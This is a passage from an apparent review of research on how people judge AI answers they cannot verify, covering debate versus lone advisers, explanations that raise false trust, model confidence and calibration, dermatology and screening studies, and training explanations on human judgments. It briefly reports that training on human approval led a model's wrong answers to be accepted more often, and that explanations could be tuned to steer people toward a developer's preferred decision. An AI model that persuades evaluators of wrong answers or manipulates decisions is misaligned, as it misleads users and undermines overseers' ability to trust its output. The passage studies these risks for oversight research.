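These participants were less accurate than someone who always defers to the model, but they could partly tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Each person faced one question on which the model's answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 got it right. If undecided people count as accepting the wrong answer, the false acceptance rate was about 62%. The overall accuracy implies that participants accepted about 82% of the right answers, so discrimination, the difference between the two rates, was about 20 points. Someone who always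 defers has a false acceptance rate of 100% and no discrimination.

Only some of those 72 successes came from checking. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had chosen the wrong one when the researchers tested it beforehand. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its statements, or both. A model that was consistently wrong would give people fewer clues.

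In the second experiment, the participants could look for the missing context. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks, and asked them to research each one online for about 20 minutes. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and explanation first. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For one Lojban question, GPT-4's explanation depended on which of two verbs meant "cry" and which meant "scream", and both verbs were on the list.

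People with the list of suggested questions were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, again no better than GPT-4's 75%. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would help a non-expert, so a better list might have helped.

Doing research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think people may have become more confident each time they found support for any part of the explanation, although the mistake could be in another part. The tenant could make the same error by looking up clause 14, confirming that it says what the chatbot claimed, and checking nothing else.

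Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few to show that working without the answers is better, but the result suggests that the questions were not too hard to research.

Recchia and colleagues also questioned an encouraging 2022 result from Bowman and colleagues, who had found that people who consulted a language model did better than either the people or the model alone, both on exam questions and on QuALITY. In the new analysis, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. This would make sense if many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

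That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone catching a mistake. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model gets 70% right both on those questions and on the rest. Together they score 79% (30% plus 70% of the remaining 70%), 9 points more than the model alone. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, they score 96.5%, and the gain shrinks to 1.5 points.

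The evidence for this account is indirect, because people may have had longer conversations about the questions they found harder. Recchia and colleagues also note that the account does not explain the gains on QuALITY, where nobody could know the answers from general knowledge.

### What an opponent adds

A lone adviser can mislead the judge by leaving something out, and the judge has to guess what it might be. An opponent who has read the same text knows what is missing and has a reason to mention it. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the sessions where a lone human adviser led the judge to the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Khan and colleagues found that this was also the most common error with AI advisers.

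Judges can also learn from what an opponent does not dispute. If debater B says the order was real and A does not dispute it when given the chance, the judge has some reason to believe B. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge lacks this evidence for the consultant's claims. Michael and colleagues suggest this is why their debaters used fewer quotations than their consultants.

Debate only helps a judge who can't see the text if one debater catches the other's mistakes. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong judgment, the debater with the right answer failed to use important evidence from the story. Weak arguments from the debater with the right answer were also the most common cause of error in Khan and colleagues' debates. In the human debates, some judges decided without waiting for a reply. A quarter of the mistaken judgments came after a single round, and in 8% the judge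 stopped immediately after changing her mind. The researchers suggest that requiring an extra round would fix both problems.

The judge also needs a way to check evidence. Khan and colleagues warn that, without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of the story, and the judge could not tell which version was real. Verification shows that a quoted line is in the story, but it doesn't show whether a later line reverses it, so the judge still depends on the opposing debater to point out the later line.

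In the story experiments, one of the two answers is always right, and both debaters have the text that settles the question. A real user can't count on either condition. The tenant could give her lease to a second model and ask it to argue that she may not sublet. That model would be more likely to cite clause 22, and she could check the quotation by reading one page instead of 60. A single text that sets out arguments for and against could also mention the clause, but no opponent would point out what its author had missed.

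If the second model were a copy of the first, it might also overlook clause 22. The tenant would then have read two confident arguments without learning that the clause existed, and she might trust the first answer more because the second model had not refuted it.

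## Users judging AI answers they cannot check

Most people who ask a chatbot a hard question have no opposing adviser to point out what the chatbot left out. They get an answer, usually with an explanation, and decide whether to believe it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested several versions of this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems that most participants could not solve.

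### Exam problems with half the answers wrong

The problems were maths, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to check the answer. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment on top of a $3 fee.

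The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer only
- the answer with R1's reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it wrote before answering
- the answer with a short summary of the trace, similar to what commercial chatbots show
- the answer with a one-sided explanation of up to 250 words
- the answer with up to 250 words of reasons why it might be right and up to 250 words of reasons why it might be wrong

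Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations and the arguments on both sides. For the one-sided version, its instructions were to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

### Two ways to count misplaced trust

Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It differs from the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people accept, and one can rise while the other falls.

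The paper reports precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, which is the share of right answers that people accept. Because half the answers were right, these two figures are enough to calculate the false acceptance rate:

false acceptance rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

With the answer only, recall was 60.9% and precision 53.3%, which gives 0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533, or about 53%. The table uses the same calculation for every condition.

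| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (false acceptance rate) | Discrimination | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 points | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 17 points | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 points | 43.6% |
| Arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 40.9% |

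The paper also gives acceptance rates for wrong answers directly, and they differ from these by about a point at most.

People who saw one-sided explanations had the highest false acceptance rate, but people who saw only the answer had the highest false trust, meaning the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Each group judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. People with one-sided explanations accepted about 5 more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, but also about 14 more right ones, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of what they accepted.

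False trust also depends on how often the model is right. If 90% of the answers had been right and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust with one-sided explanations would have been about 8% instead of 44%. False trust helps a user decide how far to rely on the answers she accepts, but it is less useful for comparing explanations, because a better model lowers it even when people judge the same way.

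### What 25 people per condition can show

The paper's figures don't support its abstract's claim that arguments on both sides were the only condition that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read the reasoning trace did this just as well as people who read arguments on both sides, with the same accuracy (60.4%), and every group given explanations did better than the answer-only group.

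People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about as many wrong ones. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as the answer-only group, but more of the answers they accepted were right. A tenant who risks eviction if she is wrong would probably want the arguments on both sides, because people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers.

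These differences are uncertain, however. Even if all the judgments had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 11-point gap in false acceptance between one-sided explanations and arguments on both sides would run from about −3 to 25 points. For the 5-point gap between one-sided explanations and the answer alone, it would run from about −9 to 19. The true intervals are probably wider, because each person made eight judgments and four of the eight problems were the same for everyone.

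The main text says that traces and one-sided explanations "significantly increased false trust", but it reports no significance tests, and both lowered false trust as the paper defines it. The study gives some reason to think that one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, both correct and incorrect, but it would take a much larger study to establish that they increase false acceptance.

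Some participants could check the answers after all. Before seeing each answer, people said whether they knew how to solve the problem. When they said they knew it immediately, they judged 80% of answers correctly with no explanation. When they said they could not solve it, the results were as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy when people could not solve the problem |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 46.7% |
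| One-sided explanation | 51.2% |
| Arguments on both sides | 56.7% |
| Summary of the trace | 57.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 58.9% |

These cases are the closest to the tenant's, and in them the arguments on both sides had no advantage over the trace. The groups are even smaller here, so the order could easily change in another study.

The arguments against an answer were also weaker than those of an opponent in a debate, at least in the example the paper prints. The problem was to evaluate an integral, and R1's answer was right. The arguments against it listed mistakes someone might make, such as getting the sign of a term wrong, but didn't identify any in R1's work. A reader who notices this might take the lack of a definite error as a good sign, but one who doesn't might reject a right answer.

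### The explanations people called helpful

After judging each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached the answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the arguments on both sides, 64% of the summaries and 57% of the traces.

People found the one-sided explanations most helpful for understanding R1's work, but DeepSeek V3 wrote them from the question and the answer, without seeing how R1 had worked. R1 did write the traces, though they may not faithfully show how it reached its answers.

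People also accepted more of the answers whose traces they found helpful (87%) than of the others (36%). They judged more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful (67%) than when they found it helpful (56%). But they rated the trace after making their decision, and someone who had just decided that an answer was wrong had an obvious reason to call its trace unhelpful. The difference in accuracy therefore doesn't show that unhelpful traces improve judgment.

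### What the model's confidence could tell a reader

A polished explanation can also hide a model's uncertainty. Language models assign a probability to each possible next piece of text, so researchers can measure a model's confidence in its answer. Users rarely see these figures. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this confidence with people's confidence in the same answers after reading the model's explanations.

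The researchers used GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 for multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o for trivia. All three models are now old. The researchers selected questions on which the models had varying degrees of confidence, which made the models look less accurate than usual. The small GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's default explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

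The researchers measured the accuracy of these estimates with expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence. In each bin, they took the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

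ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total across all bins, conf_b is the average confidence in the bin and acc_b is the share of its answers that were right. Suppose a person gives 60 answers an average probability of 90%, and 60% of them are right. She gives another 40 answers an average of 55%, and 50% of them are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20.

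As with the trivia estimates, people can be well calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
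|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o (small version), calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o (small version), AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With the default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' confidence separated the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration error was roughly twice the model's, mostly because they overestimated the answers' accuracy. On the trivia questions, their calibration was nearly as good as the model's. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a multiple-choice topic were not clearly better at judging the answers.

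### Length and wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. The text might begin "I am not sure the answer is B", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some versions gave a long explanation, some a short one, and some only the statement of confidence, with median lengths of 115, 34 and 9 words for GPT-3.5.

People were more confident in answers that sounded more certain and in answers with longer explanations. But the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence.

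Both figures are low partly because the researchers showed each answer with all three levels of confidence, to different people, regardless of the model's actual confidence. Anyone who took the wording seriously was often misled. This design could also have hidden a small benefit of the reasons in the longer explanations, but it doesn't explain why those explanations raised confidence.

The last column of the table comes from the same experiment, but the researchers kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" at 65% confidence or below and "sure" above 75%. People's calibration and AUC improved for all three models.

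Nobody in this analysis used a chatbot that adjusted its wording. The researchers also chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be with new readers. Averaged over all the cut-off points they tried for GPT-3.5, AUC was 0.649, still better than the 0.589 with default explanations.

The low-confidence versions also differed in content, because the prompt asked the model to write why it was not sure. The text could therefore contain reasons against the answer, as the arguments on both sides did in the exam study. In a smaller experiment with 81 people, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 to rewrite their default explanations with more or less confidence, and the results were similar. The extra reasons are therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement.

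Participants judged the model's answers better when the wording matched its confidence, but their own accuracy on the multiple-choice questions did not improve. When they rejected the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. People who know that an answer is doubtful may still not know a better one, but outside an experiment they can seek help, for example by asking a lawyer before subletting.

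### Sources and inconsistencies

The explanation itself may also give a reader clues that the answer is wrong. Palod and colleagues summarise *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment with general knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent.

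Sources and inconsistencies probably help readers judge an AI's answer in different ways. Readers can use a source to find some of the missing context. They can notice an inconsistency without any of that context, because they know the two statements cannot both be true even if they don't know which is false.

Neither would reliably protect the tenant. A link to clause 14 might not lead her to clause 22, and an explanation can be consistent without ever mentioning clause 22.

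### A task where explanations helped people find errors

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a task where explanations did much more than persuade, although the results so far might suggest that a plain explanation does little else. They gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each question came with an AI prediction, which was right for six questions and wrong for four. The students were split into four groups of 20, which differed in what came with the prediction.

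The researchers measured what they call error recovery, which is how often people chose the right option after the AI had predicted a wrong one. This is a stricter measure than how often people rejected the wrong prediction, because someone can reject it and then choose another wrong option.

| What people saw | Agreed with right predictions | Recovered from wrong predictions | Overall accuracy |
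|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and GPT-5 explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read GPT-5's explanations accepted more of the AI's correct predictions and also recovered from more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. If the explanations had only persuaded people, they should have recovered from fewer wrong predictions.

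The type of question may be part of the reason. An LSAT question contains the whole argument to be analysed, so a reader can compare the explanation with the text, though she may lack the skill or patience to work through every option. An integral is also fully visible, but a high school graduate may not know the methods needed to check each step.

The prompt also asked GPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four options, and Cohen and colleagues showed the generated text unedited. If participants saw all four explanations, they could use them to compare the AI's choice with the alternatives. This would fit the exam study, where arguments on both sides had the lowest false acceptance rate. An experiment could test whether the comparison matters by giving one group only the explanation for the predicted option.

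The probabilities were less useful, apparently because GPT-5 often stated very high ones even when its prediction was wrong. The researchers asked the model to state its probabilities, whereas Steyvers and colleagues calculated theirs from a model's internal probabilities. Wording that matches a model's confidence can help only if that confidence is lower when the model is wrong.

With 20 people and four wrong predictions, each recovery rate comes from 80 judgments. The rates of 47.5% and 27.5% represent 38 and 22 successes, all on the same four questions. Four other questions might have given a smaller difference, or none.

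In a second task, 100 students in five groups chose which of eight pictures completed a pattern, and the results suggested the opposite. People who read explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong predictions, the lowest rate of any group with AI help. People who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%. But the differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant (p = .055). The groups also solved different sets of puzzles, with predictions from different models, so even a clear difference might not have come from the explanations.

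An experiment with 27 students better isolated the effect of explanations. They solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then saw its explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced it. The prediction raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, and the explanation or heatmap left it almost unchanged at 48.8%. Average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after students saw the explanation or heatmap. When the prediction was wrong, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation, so again there was no sign that explanations made people worse at recovering from errors.

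Cohen and colleagues revised their main claim to reflect this. They wrote in an earlier version that explanations "substantially suppress" recovery from errors in the visual task. In the revised discussion, they report that the differences in recovery were not significant and that no single kind of support was consistently best. They kept the paper's title, which now fits the results less well.

People also gave the most useful explanations the highest ratings, an exception to the common finding that ratings do not identify them. On the LSAT questions, people rated GPT-5's explanations highest for understanding, clarity and trust, and those explanations led to the highest accuracy. In the visual task, the group shown probabilities gave the highest ratings and was the most accurate.

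### When these judgments become a training signal

What developers reward matters a great deal when they train models on people's judgments. For example, a developer might have to choose between rewarding the one-sided explanations and rewarding the arguments on both sides from the exam study.

| What the developer rewards | One-sided explanation | Arguments on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| People accept the answer | 66.0% | 57.3% |
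| People call the explanation helpful | 83.0% | 72.4% |
| People judge the answer correctly | 58.3% | 60.4% |

Rewarding acceptance or helpfulness would favour the one-sided explanation, even though it had the highest false acceptance rate. Rewarding correct judgments would favour giving arguments on both sides, but by a margin too small to rely on. Training repeats this kind of choice many thousands of times, so a model can learn habits that slightly raise approval even if no single rater notices them. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this may be why default explanations sound more confident than the model is.

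Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that after training on human approval, a model did not get better at its tasks, but evaluators accepted a larger share of its wrong answers.

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Shu, Guo and colleagues tried rewarding correct decisions instead. Their readers had to decide whether a person or an AI wrote a short post. The human posts came from Reddit before ChatGPT's release, and GPT-5.4 wrote an AI version of each from a summary. The explanations gave hints such as "look for informal language", but no verdict.

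The researchers first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who saw hints from ordinary models. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers then trained a small program, the simulator, to predict how likely readers were to say that an AI had written a post, given the post and its hints.

Finally, they trained the language model Qwen 3.6 to write new hints, using the simulator in place of human readers. If q is the predicted probability that a reader will decide correctly, the main part of the reward is

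reward = max(1 + ln q, −5).

A hint with q = 0.9 scores about 0.9, one with q = 0.5 scores 0.3, and one with q = 0.1 scores −1.3. The logarithm especially penalizes hints that lead most readers to the wrong conclusion. If the reward were for approval, a hint that convinced everyone of something false could score as well as one that convinced them of the truth.

The researchers tested the result on 693 new participants, who made 7,455 decisions about posts not used in the training. They estimated accuracy with a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and between posts.

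| How the researchers trained the hints | Estimated accuracy of readers |
|---|---|
| Simulator based on human decisions | 63.7% |
| Simulator based on decisions by a language model | 55.1% |
| Preferences of an LLM judge | 51.0% |

Another version, which rewarded Qwen for reaching the right verdict itself, also did worse than the one trained on human decisions. The comparison with simulated decisions is the most informative because that version differed only in where the decisions came from. A language model standing in for the reader was right 76.4% of the time, so its decisions were a poor guide to what would help people. The LLM judge preferred hints that suggested a human author for over 83% of the AI posts, which would mislead readers.

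Readers did improve, but they may not have learned much from the hints. Qwen could have learned to guess whether a person or an AI wrote a post and to choose hints that suggest its guess. In an example from Shu and colleagues, an AI post contains the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous". One hint might point to the phrase's balanced structure, which suggests an AI, and another to its informal emotion, which suggests a person. Readers who follow such hints would become more accurate by adopting the model's guess, without learning to recognise AI text. Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined highlights improved users' decisions in much the same way, although they were unrelated to how the system decided.

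To find out, researchers could have readers practise with hints and then judge new posts without them. They could also show one group only the model's verdict. The final experiment had neither a verdict-only group nor a group without hints, so it can't show how much better the trained hints are than no explanation.

A developer who wants agreement instead of accuracy could also use the same method. Shu and colleagues cite earlier work, by Fukuchi and Yamada and by Li and Yin, that used predictions of people's behaviour to choose or alter explanations so that people would make a particular decision. The developer would only have to change the target of the reward from the correct decision to the one they prefer.

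To reward correct decisions, a developer must know which decisions are correct. Shu and colleagues knew who had written every post because they had built the collection themselves. To train an AI system to explain leases in this way, a developer would need many leases for which a lawyer had already determined whether the tenant may sublet, and the decisions of tenants who had read the explanations. The tenant's own lease would not have to be among those leases, but the method would work for her only if her lease raised similar problems.

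## The same AI explanations shown to experts and to laypeople

Most of the people who judged chatbot answers in the experiments so far were not experts. Experts might have accepted the same wrong answers, so the results cannot show how much a lack of expertise contributed to the mistakes.

Suppose the tenant and a housing lawyer both read the chatbot's explanation of clause 14, and neither has seen the rest of the lease. The lawyer might notice a problem, because she knows leases often treat furnished flats separately. She might also be stricter, refusing to rely on any answer that doesn't quote the clause, and more willing to overrule the chatbot when she disagrees.

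These advantages would affect the results differently. Someone who is better at noticing errors accepts fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, so discrimination improves. A stricter standard leads a person to accept fewer answers, both right and wrong. Willingness to overrule the AI matters only once a person doubts its answer, and they may still accept the answer despite that doubt.

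### Laypeople judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues tested laypeople and physicians on skin conditions in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same main figures for the published version.

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at photos and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Each person judged 12 photos, with and without help from an AI that was right about ten of them. The help took one of four forms:

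- the AI's prediction and its confidence
- the prediction and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it
- the prediction and similar photos with the same diagnosis
- the prediction and a written explanation by GPT-4V, an older language model that can read images

An image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V then gave reasons for them, even when they were wrong. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so a layperson had little reason to doubt the explanation.

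AI help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, mostly because people got better at recognising harmless moles. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of help. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Kind of help | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | −6.0 |
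| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | −5.8 |
| Similar photos | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | −6.1 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | −7.7 |

Because there were only two possible answers, these losses mean that false acceptance rose by 21.1 points with written explanations and by 14.6 points with the prediction alone. Most of the harm came from the prediction. The explanation added to it, but the statistical evidence for that extra harm is modest (p = .035).

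Written explanations still gave the largest overall gain, because the AI was right five times out of six. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, its help would lower their accuracy once it was right less than about 61% of the time (21.1 / 34.5).

Laypeople also seemed insensitive to the quality of the explanations, which three dermatologists had scored for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, written explanations had a more noticeable advantage over heatmaps and similar photos among explanations the dermatologists had scored as poor.

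### Physicians and a harder task

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a much harder task. They looked at photos of 34 possible conditions and typed up to three diagnoses, most likely first. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Xu and colleagues warn that the two experiments are not directly comparable.

Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI help raised this by 21.5 points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, but the difference was not significant. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of help, so the researchers conclude that physicians resist bad advice.

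The accuracy figures don't fully support that conclusion. Physicians were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The task also had many possible wrong answers, unlike the choice between melanoma and nevus. A physician who changed a wrong diagnosis of psoriasis to the AI's wrong diagnosis of eczema would have accepted bad advice without becoming less accurate. To measure false acceptance, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

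The results do suggest that physicians were cautious, even when the AI was right. With AI help, their first diagnosis was right in 33% of cases. The AI was right in 79% of cases, so physicians put its correct diagnosis first in at most about 42% of those cases. Their three diagnoses included the right one in about 60% of all cases, so they seem to have often added the AI's diagnosis to their list without putting it first. Either a reluctance to give up their own first choice or a strict standard would explain this, even if they noticed no errors.

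A fairer comparison is between the physicians and 320 medical students who did the same task. The researchers called participants deferential if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong, and a larger share of students than physicians met this definition (p = .037). However, less skilled people would look more deferential on this measure even if they never followed the AI, because each person saw only two or three wrong predictions. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of getting none of those cases right.

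The clearest benefit for physicians was that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. For laypeople, written explanations weakened this match when the AI was wrong. In Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that a clinician checks the explanation against a diagnosis she already has in mind, while a non-expert uses it to form an opinion.

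Other research on physicians is mixed. Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI misled medical experts too, and a paper from August 2026 is titled *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Explanations can help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) of 79.9% when they saw only the AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations. The gain did not vary with the dermatologists' experience.

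### Experts and laypeople rating the same text

*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) gave AI experts and laypeople the same material, whereas the physicians and laypeople in the skin study saw different cases. Nine experts and 11 laypeople rated answers to questions about two AI systems, one that assessed loan applications and one that assessed diabetes risk. Each of the 20 dialogues had two versions of the answer, one from a fixed template and one from a GPT model.

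Both groups found the GPT answers more coherent, plausible and useful. The ratings for factual correctness, on a five-point scale, were more complicated.

| What the answer explained | Experts, template | Experts, GPT | Laypeople, template | Laypeople, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge about the subject | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Changes that would alter the decision | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
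| How much each input mattered | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| All answers | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

According to the paper's abstract, experts rated the GPT answers as less accurate than the templates, while laypeople rated them as more accurate. The difference in the experts' ratings is statistically significant, but the laypeople's 0.2-point difference in favor of GPT is not (p = .42). The two groups gave the GPT answers almost the same average score. They disagreed mainly about the templates, which experts rated almost a full point higher than laypeople did.

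The experts seemed better at noticing errors. GPT made its worst mistakes when explaining how important each input was, because it sometimes misread which direction the bars in a chart pointed. The experts scored those answers 2.35 and the answers about background knowledge 4.60. Laypeople's scores for the two kinds of answers differed by only one point.

The two groups may also have applied different standards. The templates were sometimes technical and less polished, and laypeople may have rated them lower for that, even though the question was about accuracy. Both groups were told to judge only from the information on the screen, so laypeople had the same source material as the experts, but they may have lacked practice in comparing an explanation with a chart.

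These differences are tentative. Only three experts and four laypeople gave complete ratings for every dialogue, and a technical fault hid the charts from some participants, so the researchers had to collect extra ratings. On factual correctness, even the three experts who agreed most with one another agreed barely more than they would by chance (Krippendorff's alpha 0.02).

Experts, like laypeople, more often chose the less accurate GPT answer when asked which version they preferred overall. A developer who trained a model on experts' overall preferences could therefore reward fluent answers that the same experts had rated lower for accuracy.

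### Screeners who could overrule the AI

Noticing a problem helps little if people follow the AI's advice anyway. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, studied this in a competition run by MIT Solve, which holds challenges for projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 proposals to decide which should advance. One group worked without AI, one saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and one saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

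Four experts set the benchmark for correct decisions, and the recommendations alone moved screeners closer to it. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the researchers' later paper as finding that explanations brought no such improvement, although people complied with them more.

According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the explanations reduced the number of proposals that screeners wrongly advanced but substantially increased the number they wrongly rejected. Such a shift could leave overall accuracy unchanged. In a hypothetical case where wrongly advanced proposals fall from 15 to 8 and wrongly rejected ones rise from 10 to 17, screeners still make 25 errors, but they reject seven more good proposals.

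The screeners seem to have become stricter rather than better at telling good proposals from bad, since better judgment would have reduced both kinds of error. The researchers think screeners accepted the persuasive text instead of checking the proposals themselves. A written rationale may also make a rejection easier to defend, because the screener can repeat its reasons.

Okoone reports that screeners agreed with the model about 75% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 54% for people who worked without AI. If so, the explanations mainly changed which recommendations people followed. With explanations, screeners followed more of the model's rejections, including wrong ones.

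The benchmark is also limited because the four experts judged which proposals deserved to advance before anyone knew which projects would succeed. A screener who disagreed with them might have noticed something they missed or valued different things.

The experiment could also have tested whether expertise protects people from persuasive explanations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the screeners were experts and 156 were not. But Wright and Okoone describe all 228 as experienced and give results only for the whole group, so readers can't tell whether the experts resisted the explanations better.

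### Knowing enough and not checking

Even people with the knowledge to spot an error may not use it. In a 2026 study from Radboud University, participants had passed a knowledge quiz but still missed most of the errors in fluent chatbot text. If the quiz covered the facts that the text got wrong, they didn't miss those errors for lack of knowledge. They may have had no reason to compare the text with what they knew.

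An invented calculation shows why a sensible expert might stop checking. Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

e × d × L > c.

Suppose a wrong answer about the lease costs $500 and checking an answer takes $20 worth of the reader's time. If the tenant would find 30% of errors, checking is worthwhile for her only when the chatbot is wrong more than about 13% of the time. If the lawyer would find 90%, her threshold is about 4%. If the chatbot's error rate is below that, the lawyer also does better on average by accepting every answer, so she misses the same errors as the tenant. The lawyer's threshold would be higher if her time cost more.

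Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research that reaches a similar conclusion about employees. As AI errors become rarer, a company has to pay people much more to keep reviewing output that is almost always correct. Expertise therefore probably protects people least when the model is very reliable, unless errors are serious enough to justify checking.

People who give their own answer first have something to compare with the AI's. In the skin study, some participants made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion, and others saw the suggestion first. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share that Xu and colleagues classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher for those who saw the suggestion first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* calls this the weak point in physicians' resistance.

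However, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group, and the measure of deference has the same flaw as before. The benefit of answering first probably also depends on expertise. The lawyer could write down which clauses she expects to restrict subletting and then look for them in the chatbot's explanation, while the tenant could only write down a guess.

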